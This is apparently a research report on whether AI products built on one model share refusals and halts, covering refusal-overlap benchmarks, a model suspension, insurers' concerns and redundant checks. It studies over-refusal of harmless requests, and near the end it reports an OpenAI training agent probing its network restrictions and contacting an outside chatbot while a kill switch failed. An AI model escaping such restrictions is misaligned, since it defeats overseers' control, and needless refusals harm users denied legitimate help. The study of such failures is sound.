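### A refusal leaves no evidence that it was wrong

A provider can't correct *s* without knowing which refusals were mistakes, and refusing a request gives no evidence of whether it was harmless. Answering the question about the tracking device would at least have given some chance of learning what followed. Hedden and Raghavan say their theorem on exploration gives a strong reason to favour polyculture wherever one agent's choice doesn't limit the choices open to others. Refusals meet this condition. Deployers can learn whether trouble follows from such questions if one of them answers them for a year, but not if they all refuse.

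The theorem fits this case imperfectly because it assumes that agents see the result of whatever they choose, and a provider seldom learns what a user did with an answer. The evidence providers do get will also be lopsided, because a harmful answer may turn up in a police report or a newspaper, while a false refusal appears only in a log. Providers may therefore tighten their filters after visible mistakes and have little reason to loosen them.

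Providers do have one advantage over employers, since they can reread a refused request in full. Reviewers could pick out the obviously innocent requests from a sample. They couldn't do this with the question about trackers, because the woman and the stalker used the same words. A provider could also answer a small random share of borderline requests and watch for signs of misuse, but only where a wrong answer would do little damage.

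### One list, many banks

Banks have relied on a shared screening list for years, and an error in it can lead many of them to refuse the same customer. The list, World-Check, is a database of people and organisations that may pose a risk to banks. It had over 10,000 subscribers, including most of the world's banks, and listed an estimated 2.7 million people and organisations, according to *World-Check*, a post from the law firm Farrer & Co (Patrick, 2017). Middle East Eye's *London mosque launches legal case to be taken off terrorism database* reports that 49 of the 50 biggest banks used it.

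The World-Check database had listed Finsbury Park Mosque in London under "Terrorism" because of press reports that predated the mosque's reorganisation. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014 without giving a reason, and several other banks refused to take it as a customer. The mosque learned of the entry only when journalists told it in 2015. It sued for libel, and in 2017 Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, admitted that the entry was wrong, apologised and paid damages. Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over "terrorism" allegation* (2017) gives the text of the apology.

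Banks use something close to a threshold rule, since no other customer gained the account that the mosque lost. The Islington Tribune's *News agency’s ‘sorry’ over Finsbury Park Mosque ‘terrorism’ allegations* reports that the mosque eventually opened an account with a Qatari bank, so the exclusion wasn't total. The case also doesn't prove that the list caused the exclusion. According to the statement in court, the mosque "infers" this, and no bank confirmed it. The mosque had once been notorious, so some banks might have refused it after reading the old press reports themselves.

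Such a list serves the same purpose as a shared filter. A money launderer can try every bank and needs only one careless one. But the arrangement made errors very hard to find. Patrick writes that subscribers had to keep a listing secret from the person listed, and that banks don't have to explain why they close an account. World-Check told subscribers not to end a relationship solely because of an entry, but a bank that wanted to check an entry couldn't ask the customer about it.

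The entries could also rest on weak sources. Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database* found that World-Check had used Wikipedia as a source for links to suspected terrorism. Patrick warns that competing databases probably draw on the same or similar sources, so he advises anyone with a false entry to write to all the main providers. Switching to a bank that used a different list might not have helped the mosque.

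## Do products built on the same model refuse the same requests?

The calculations about refusals assumed that deployers of one model share some refusals, and that a user who switches to a different model gets a fairly independent decision. Researchers can check both assumptions by sending identical requests to several models, or to one model through several routes. Such tests support the first assumption for some providers and topics, but other models refuse little beyond what the deployer tells them to refuse.

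### Two providers' models on the same prompts

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 language models on a new set of about 1,100 prompts that sound dangerous but that a model can answer safely. For several of the models, it also measured how much each pair's refusals overlapped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. Switching to the other model would therefore have produced an answer for about a third of the prompts GPT-4.5 refused and a little less than a quarter of those Claude refused.

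GPT-4.5 refused 77% of the prompts that Claude refused, but it also refused more than half of all the prompts, so the two models refused the same prompt at most about 1.5 times as often as they would by chance. The two overlap figures also imply that Claude refused about 87% as many prompts as GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 refused 55% of all the prompts, Claude refused about 48%, and both refused about 37%, compared with 26% if their refusals were independent.

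Measured agreement also depends on the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues generated candidates with a language model and kept only those that at least one of four screening models refused. Eight models refused 41% of the finished test set on average, but only 6% of a sample from OR-Bench, an earlier and larger set of the same kind. Dropping the prompts that no model refuses makes agreement look weaker compared with chance. Suppose two models each refuse 100 of 10,000 ordinary requests, and 40 of these refusals coincide. If the models refused independently, about one joint refusal would be expected, so they jointly refuse 40 times as often as chance. If a researcher keeps only 200 of the requests, including every one that either model refuses, each model refuses half of them. About 50 joint refusals would then be expected by chance, so the same 40 look slightly below chance.

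In both versions of this example, the second model refuses 40% of what the first refuses. That share is more useful to a user deciding whether to try another product, because it is her chance of a second refusal. Still, the 67% and 77% figures may not hold for everyday requests. The four screening models did not include GPT-4.5 or Claude, so the test set lacks prompts that only the stricter commercial models would refuse, and the true overlap could be higher or lower.

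The overlap was above 80% for prompts that Qwen2.5-32B or DeepSeek-V3 refused. Zhang and colleagues think these two models mostly refuse prompts that other models also treat as problematic, which would make these prompts the equivalent of hard cases. If so, a user who gets a refusal from either one has little to gain from trying a stricter model.

### Providers that refuse at very different rates

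The differences were much larger in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026), which sent 141 prompts about computational protein design to 19 models, five times each. The prompts came in groups of three that set the same research task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, and one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. The test can't show which refusals of the two riskier kinds of prompt were mistakes, so only the harmless prompts measure false refusals.

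On those harmless prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third of the time, and the remaining 13 models 6% or less. These rates alone set limits on how much refusals can overlap. Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0% of the prompts, so it can have refused at most 4% of those that Opus 4.7 refused. Kimi refused so many prompts that it must have refused at least 89% of those that Opus 4.7 refused, so an 89% overlap would not be evidence of a common cause.

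Models also refuse different kinds of task. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the prompts that asked for data-analysis scripts, across all three risk groups. Three of the Claude models refused 47% or 48% of them, well below their rates for protein design. Each of those Claude models therefore answered at least half of the data-analysis prompts that GPT-5.5 refused.

Weidener and colleagues also report that DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse the opposite prompts from Claude, with correlations of −0.23 to −0.33 between its refusals and those of the four Claude models. This is weak evidence, because in the main results R1 refused only 0.3% of the time, or about two answers out of 705, which is too few to support such a correlation. The calculation probably also counted answers that were empty, cut off or off topic. The paper gives R1's refusal rate on the harmless prompts as 0.4% in one place and 11.9% in another.

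### Models from one provider

If a provider's general policy determined its refusals, all its models would refuse the same requests. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 nearly did. They disagreed on six of 703 matched attempts, and on each of the 141 prompts they gave the same result in most attempts. If a deployer had switched from one to the other, its users would have seen almost no change in refusals.

Opus 4.7 refused everything that the two earlier models did, plus 23 more prompts, 21 of which were about harmless proteins. Every deployer that upgraded would have started making the same new false refusals. Until all of them had upgraded, a user could have avoided many of these refusals by switching to a product still on Opus 4.6, which would have answered at least 56% of the harmless requests that 4.7 refused.

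The differences are larger between a provider's big and small models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3% of Weidener and colleagues' harmless prompts, and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. On the FalseReject prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 58%, so Sonnet must have answered at least 31% of the prompts Haiku refused. That minimum is nearly as high as the share of GPT-4.5's refused prompts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered. Switching to another company's model may therefore help a user no more than switching to a more lenient model from the same company.

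Anthropic already uses this kind of switch. When its filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 computing tasks, nine times each, and counted the attempts in which a provider's safety filters intervened. About 221 of Fable 5's 801 attempts included at least one request that Opus 4.8 answered. Only seven of the 801 ended in a refusal, so the switch let at least 214 of the 221 continue.

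Falling back to Opus 4.8 didn't help with one protein-design task, which every Claude model in the test refused at least once. Opus 4.8 was already handling all of Fable 5's requests on that task, and it refused too. No other provider's filters intervened on the task, which suggests a cause that the Claude models share. Refusals occurred in 12 of the four Claude models' 36 attempts on this task, compared with 55 of 3,204 (1.7%) across all 89 tasks. The other 24 attempts ran without a refusal, so a user who tried again had a fair chance of getting through.

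A security task drew 18 interventions, from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters, which suggests that something about the request itself triggered them. On most other tasks, the Claude models differed a good deal. The filters intervened in 39 of Opus 5's 801 attempts, seven times each for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and twice for Opus 4.8. Almost all of the requests that Opus 5 refused would therefore have gone through with Opus 4.8.

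### One model under different instructions

To test how much a deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt) affect refusals, Weidener and colleagues reran 36 of their prompts on five models with four new system prompts. One was empty, one described the model as a senior researcher who uses judgment about risk, one described the user as a credentialed scientist doing approved work, and one told the model to refuse when in doubt. The table shows the share of answers that were refusals under each of these and under the original neutral system prompt.

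| Model | Neutral | None | Senior researcher | Credentialed user | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

If each column represents a deployer, the deployers using either Claude model come close to making a single shared decision. Both models refused all 24 prompts in the riskier groups every time, whatever the instructions. A researcher with a legitimate reason to ask one of those questions would have gained nothing by switching between these products.

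The system prompt made more difference to the 12 harmless prompts. Sonnet refused them 41.7% of the time with the neutral system prompt and 61.7% of the time when the system prompt vouched for the user as a credentialed scientist. A deployer that added such a line to reduce refusals would have increased them. We can't tell from these rates whether Sonnet refused the same harmless prompts each time. Under three of the five system prompts, it refused exactly 25 of 60 attempts, which is consistent with always refusing the same five prompts, but the published figures don't list which prompts it refused.

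Nova Pro refused almost none of these prompts until the deployer asked for caution, and then it refused 87%. If nine deployers gave it ordinary instructions and one told it to refuse when in doubt, hardly any request would be refused by all ten products. In the formula for the shared layer, *s* is therefore close to zero for Nova Pro on these prompts, but at least two-thirds for the two Claude models.

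The Claude refusals seem to come mostly from Anthropic's filters. Most of them came back as blocked responses from Anthropic's service, and in the main test, automated judges attributed 2,218 of 2,223 Claude refusals to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter acts on the content of the request, largely independently of the deployer's instructions. They tested the whole service that deployers buy, so they can't say how the models would behave without the filter.

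The results for the other three models are less certain. One of the three automated judges in the rerun labelled 58% of the answers it was given as non-responsive, including long and substantive ones, so Weidener and colleagues changed their definition of a refusal. R1's smaller changes could result from this problem, but the jump in Nova Pro's refusals is too large to dismiss. The prompts also come from a field where Anthropic's filters are unusually strict, so the two-thirds figure should not carry over to everyday requests.

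Products can also differ in how they word a request before it reaches the model, for example by adding context or summarising what the user typed. Weidener and colleagues cite earlier tests in which small changes in phrasing, dialect or formatting substantially altered refusal rates. Two products with identical rules could therefore get different results from the same model.

### One model through different products

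Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, compared models in their providers' own web products with the same models through the API, which developers use to build products. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts on the web but gave a score of 25 in all 20 attempts through the API.

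Chance can't explain such a consistent difference. Something in the web product probably caused the refusals, perhaps its standing instructions or an extra filter, but Scarso and colleagues couldn't see which. They also regard refusing as the most defensible response to this question, so it isn't a clear case of a false refusal. We can't estimate from one question how often two products on the same model differ in whether they refuse ordinary requests, especially when the question is about a contested claim. Such a claim probably lies close to the line between what the model will and won't do, where a small difference between products is most likely to change the result.

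GPT-5.1 Chat did the reverse, refusing only through the API, in 6 of 20 attempts in November and 3 of 20 in February 2026. The researchers had set the model's randomness setting to zero, but it still refused some attempts and answered others. If two deployers had sent this question in November and their attempts were independent, each would have had a 30% chance of being refused, but the chance of both being refused would have been only 9%. So even deployers that use one model in exactly the same way may not share refusals when the model refuses inconsistently.

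Filters can also be inconsistent. In Davidovich and colleagues' test, OpenAI's filter flagged 43 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 801 attempts. The coding tool automatically resent the request each time, and 25 of the 43 attempts then ran to completion. Li and Hai's finding that models nearly always repeat their verdicts may therefore not apply to filters when a request is borderline. By contrast, the results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not have been nearly identical if those models' refusals had varied much between attempts.

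Providers can also treat deployers differently on purpose. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified organisations a more permissive service for security work, and Anthropic has a similar programme. A competitor enrolled in OpenAI's programme might have seen far fewer refusals on the security tasks with the same model, but Davidovich and colleagues could not check this because their organisation had not enrolled.

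### Testing real products

None of these four groups sent a broad set of legitimate requests to many commercial products built on one model. Weidener and colleagues wrote their own system prompts, and Scarso and colleagues compared two ways of accessing each model on a single contested claim. A direct test would be to send the same requests to, for example, ten products built on one model and ten built on other models, then count the requests that every product in a group refused.

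The requests should be a sample of what people really ask, because a set chosen for being easy to refuse, like FalseReject, distorts the comparison with chance. Human reviewers would need to decide which requests are legitimate before seeing any answers. Researchers would need to send each request several times to tell consistent refusals from occasional ones. They would also need to send it directly to the model without any instructions. The requests that the model always refuses without instructions would give an estimate of how many refusals come from the shared model.

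Many products also decline requests because their deployers' rules make them off topic. Ten bank assistants told not to discuss medicine would all refuse medical questions, whichever models they used. Researchers could avoid attributing such refusals to a shared model by testing general-purpose assistants, or by changing the model while keeping the product the same. Some of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index let customers switch models, so researchers could test these without the deployer's help. If a refusal disappears after the switch, it came from the first model or its provider's filters. If it stays, the deployer's rules or the request itself are the more likely cause.

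Such a study would have to be large. If the shared layer refuses 1% of legitimate requests, researchers need 10,000 requests to find about 100 examples. Testing each request three times on twenty products would produce 600,000 answers. Providers could study part of this more cheaply in their own logs, which cover all their deployers, but they wouldn't see whether people they refused got an answer from a rival.

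A study would also have to collect all its answers within the same few days. On the web, Grok 4's scores for the claim about ethnic groups ranged from 10 to 92 in late October and early November 2025. Less than two weeks later they had settled between 70 and 75, with no documented change of version, while its scores through the API had stayed the same. If one product changed like this partway through a study, researchers could mistake the change for a difference between deployers.

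## What changes when the shared decision is to halt

A refusal usually comes before any work has begun, so the user loses a few seconds and gets no answer, but a halt comes in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 400. The company now has two databases that don't match, and whoever takes over must work out which records have moved and whether any of them have changed since. Starting again from the beginning might duplicate the first 400.

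Timing also matters more for halts than for refusals. If ten products refuse the same question, it matters little whether they do it in the same minute or over a year. But a company whose agents halt one at a time can ask someone to finish each task, which it can't do if they all halt together. Other deployers will need replacements at the same time, and they will probably turn to the same ones, such as the provider's older model or its main rival's.

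A limit like the fixed number of places in hiring applies again, because a person who takes over one abandoned task can't take over another at the same time.

### Halts that follow an input and halts that reach everyone

A halt can come from any layer between the model's training and the deployer's settings, but how fast it spreads depends on whether a particular input causes it. Suppose a model tends to stop when a document contains instructions it didn't expect, and a supplier sends an invoice with such a line to 40 customers. Up to 40 agents will stop, each when it opens the invoice, and other agents will carry on. This halt spreads only as fast as the invoice does, but some inputs spread quickly. Thousands of agents might read the same page of software documentation within an hour of an update, and someone who wanted to disrupt them could put such a line there.

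Withdrawing a model, by contrast, affects every agent that uses it, whatever the agent is working on. A new provider filter falls between these cases because it may reach every deployer on the same day but stops only the agents whose work triggers it.

### How many agents stop at once

Suppose *N* agents each have a probability *p* of halting in a given hour. The average number that halt is *Np*, however closely their halts are linked. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

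*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' halts. It is 0 if they halt independently and 1 if they always halt together. If agents halt independently, the number of halts has variance *Np*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds ρ*p*(1 − *p*) to this variance for each agent paired with each of the *N* − 1 others, so even a small ρ matters in a large group.

With 1,000 agents and a 1% chance of halting, the average is 10 an hour at any correlation. The standard deviation is about 3 if ρ = 0, 32 if ρ = 0.1 and 99 if ρ = 1. Suppose the company has staff who can take over 20 tasks an hour:

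| Pattern of halts | Standard deviation | Hours with more than 20 halts | Tasks left unattended in an average hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 3 | 0.15% | 0.003 |
| Rare total stops (ρ = 0.1) | 32 | 0.14% | 1 |
| Frequent partial waves (ρ = 0.1) | 32 | 12% | 6 |
| All together (ρ = 1) | 99 | 1% | 10 |

If halts are independent, 20 people are enough except for about one hour a month, and even then they fall only a task or two short. If all the agents halt together, those 20 people have nothing to do 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time 980 tasks go unattended.

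The two middle rows have the same correlation and standard deviation but describe very different problems. With rare total stops, everything stops about once in 1,000 hours and agents otherwise halt independently. With partial waves, the chance of halting varies from hour to hour, and when it is high enough to overwhelm the staff, about 73 agents halt on average. Hiring more staff would help with the waves but would do almost nothing about a total stop, for which the company needs another model ready to use.

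When inputs cause the halts, ρ is roughly the chance that two agents are working on the same input, assuming that agents always respond the same way to the same input and otherwise halt independently. With 1,000 equally common inputs, ρ is 0.001, and the standard deviation rises only from 3.1 to 4.4. If one web page accounts for a third of what the agents read, ρ is at least 0.11. These figures are theoretical, but a provider could estimate the real value from its logs by counting how often agents at different deployers halt in the same hour.

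### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for every customer three days later. The US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the reason for the complete shutdown that Karstens, a software executive, gave ITPro. It explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had about an hour and a half to comply.

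The halt reached outside customers, some of them in the middle of their work. Anthropic told developers that Fable 5 sessions already under way would end in an error and that requests to the model through its developer platform would fail, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report from am.ee. New sessions would run on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8. In ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer describes losing a development workflow to the halt.

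Access returned on 1 July, as *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported. Anthropic promised to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as it could, so deployers who bought it there may have waited longer.

We know much less about the losses the suspension caused. NDTV quotes several Indian executives, including Ashish Tandon of the security company Indusface, who called it "an operational shock". In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, he adds that hundreds of millions of people had already used the technology and run it in production. But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for many companies to have rebuilt anything important around it, and according to the same article, Indian companies had only recently begun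 to experiment with it. None of the executives gives a figure for losses.

The suspension is therefore good evidence that a stop can reach every deployer of a model within hours, but weak evidence of how much damage a stop can do. Deployers could also fall back on Anthropic's other models, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms were unaffected. Withdrawing a model that companies had relied on for a year would probably do them much more damage.

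People disagree about whether the government should have ordered the stop. It acted after Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

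When the suspension ended, every deployer of Fable 5 got the model back with a new, stricter filter. Anthropic trained the filter to block the reported technique, which it does in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Users still get an answer to these requests, but from the weaker Opus 4.8.

### Where everyone goes next

A halt sends the customers of one model to a few substitutes, which may not have room for them. Suppose one provider runs 60% of all agents, and its rivals run the other 40% and could each take on a fifth more work. The rivals could then absorb only 8% of all agents, or about 13% of those stranded. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulated freight market, shippers caused a similar problem by all choosing the same carriers.

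Two Anthropic records from June 2026 don't show that customers displaced by the suspension of Fable 5 overloaded Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute. *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 42 minutes of unusually frequent errors on 17 June, five days into the suspension, but gives no cause. *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 43 minutes of the same problem on 6 June, before Fable 5 was released.

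An ordinary fault two months later is better evidence that a substitute can fail at the same time as the model it replaces. On 24 August, several Claude models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, returned frequent errors for almost three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, warned its users of failed agent turns and blamed a fault at Anthropic, according to Pulsetic's *Cursor Status · History · Incident #6634* (2026). A company that had planned to switch between Opus 5 and Fable 5 would have found both failing. Switching between one provider's models helps when the provider withdraws one of them, but not when a fault affects its whole service.

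A rival provider may already be short of capacity when a model is halted. In September, OpenAI stopped taking new subscriptions to the $200 plan for Codex, its coding agent, after the head of Codex had warned that demand for GPT-6 Astra was unprecedented. Zhidongxi's *OpenAI上演“疯狂星期四”，四大发布，一个关停* (2026), a Chinese news report, suggests OpenAI was probably protecting its service to existing customers, especially businesses. No halt elsewhere caused this, and it applied to subscriptions, so companies buying access through OpenAI's developer platform might still have got in. But if a competitor had withdrawn its coding model that week, its individual users could not have relied on switching to this plan.

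### Agents that should have stopped

An agent can also make the opposite error and continue when it should stop, for example by paying a forged invoice. The spread formula also applies here. If 1,000 agents receive the same forged invoice and each has a 1% chance of missing the forgery, ten pay it on average. The number will be close to ten if they miss it independently, but if they share every miss, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 pay.

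Companies often add a second check to catch what the first one misses. Reliability engineers study the same arrangement in backup equipment. Two pumps rarely wear out on the same day, but a single flood can disable both. The beta-factor model, a standard way to allow for such common causes, divides each component's failures into its own and those it shares with its backup. If each check fails with probability *q*, and a fraction β of those failures are shared, both fail with probability

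β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Here β*q* is the probability of a shared failure, and the squared term is the probability that two separate failures happen to coincide. If each check misses 1% of cases and a tenth of the misses are shared, both checks miss about 0.11% of cases (0.1% + 0.008%). If we assumed the checks were independent, we would get 0.01%, so the real risk is about eleven times higher.

Almost all of that risk comes from the shared misses, so adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps:

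| Arrangement | Cases that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Two checks, 1% missed by each, a tenth of misses shared | 0.108% |
| A third check that shares the same misses | 0.100% |
| Two checks, with half as many of the misses shared | 0.059% |
| Two checks, with each missing half as many cases | 0.052% |

A second agent on the same model, looking at the same evidence, probably shares most of the first agent's misses. If each agent missed 1% and β were close to 1, both would miss nearly 1%, so the second agent would add expense but catch little that the first missed. The evidence for this is indirect. If checks on agents behave like the votes that Li and Hai studied, a model would nearly always repeat its own verdict, and two checkers from different families that each missed 1% would both miss about 0.19%. That is much better than 1%, but still nineteen times the 0.01% expected from independent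 checks.

A checker on the same model might do better if it had different information, such as the supplier's bank details on file rather than the agent's description of the payment. A simple rule that doesn't use a language model, such as a limit on payments to new accounts, should share even fewer misses with the agent. This report cites no measurements for either suggestion.

### OpenAI's September pause

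In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an automatic switch had failed to stop one of its agents. During a training exercise on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access couldn't find what it was looking for and began to probe its restrictions. It reached an outside chatbot, asked it a simple question about France, and then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. OpenAI had assumed that the network restrictions would hold and that monitoring would detect any attempt that got through. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the monitoring did raise an alert, but the switch that should have ended the run didn't work. Staff ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

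We don't know whether the failures had a common cause, so they aren't evidence for any particular value of β. They do show that detecting a problem and stopping the agent are separate steps, and that either can fail. OpenAI has since added two layers of network blocking. How much the second layer helps depends on whether the same method gets past both.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, not just the affected run. Inference is the ordinary running of a finished model, and GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so read literally this could include customers' agents, but it could also mean only OpenAI's internal work. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes the decision as a halt to training, OpenAI's second in three months. It is unclear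 from the published wording whether any customer lost tool use, so the pause is not evidence of how a provider's stop affects deployers. But OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, so deployers have reason to ask whether future pauses would include them.

A provider's power to stop every agent at once is also the quickest protection when a flaw makes all the agents on a model dangerous. If each of 1,000 deployers had a 95% chance of switching off its own agents that day, about 50 would still be running them in the evening. A provider's halt interrupts legitimate work everywhere, but removing the power to halt would be a poor way to reduce that disruption.

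### The insurers' problem

Insurers depend on losses that don't all happen together. If halts are independent, the standard deviation of the number of halts is 31% of the average for 1,000 agents and 3% for 100,000, so an insurer with many customers can predict its payouts. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is more than three times the average for both group sizes, and adding customers doesn't help.

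*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes concentration from correlation. In concentration, companies depend on the same provider or model, so one failure affects them all. In correlation, apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that correlation is harder to detect because it need not show up in any single breakdown, and the pattern may emerge only gradually through claims, complaints and lawsuits at companies with no obvious connection.

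The report rests on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It is evidence of what people in insurance and risk management expect, not of how often AI systems fail together. According to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, the report concludes that buying from several providers gives companies a false sense of security.

Toups and colleagues' results for rival companies' systems suggest that a second provider gives only limited protection against wrong answers. It gives more protection against the withdrawal of a model, as long as it has spare capacity and the withdrawal order doesn't cover both providers. When Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on 12 June, OpenAI's customers still had GPT-5.5. A second provider helps less with a halt caused by an input, because a document that makes one model stop may well make another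 stop too.

The size of the losses is unknown. Levi writes in *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the report warns they could exceed what the insurance market can pay. He adds that it advises companies not to rely on compensation alone, and to check whether they could replace an AI service or switch it off without stopping essential work. Another insurer, Allianz Commercial, has a similar worry about systems built on common foundations. It thinks publicly known cases are only a small part of all cases, according to cash.ch's *KI-bedingte Schäden wachsen laut Allianz rasant*.

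Insurers could help measure whether deployers that share a model tend to fail together, because they receive claims from many deployers, while most deployers see only their own failures. If an insurer recorded the model, version and failure date for each claim, it could check whether two customers on the same model had losses in the same week more often than two customers on different models.
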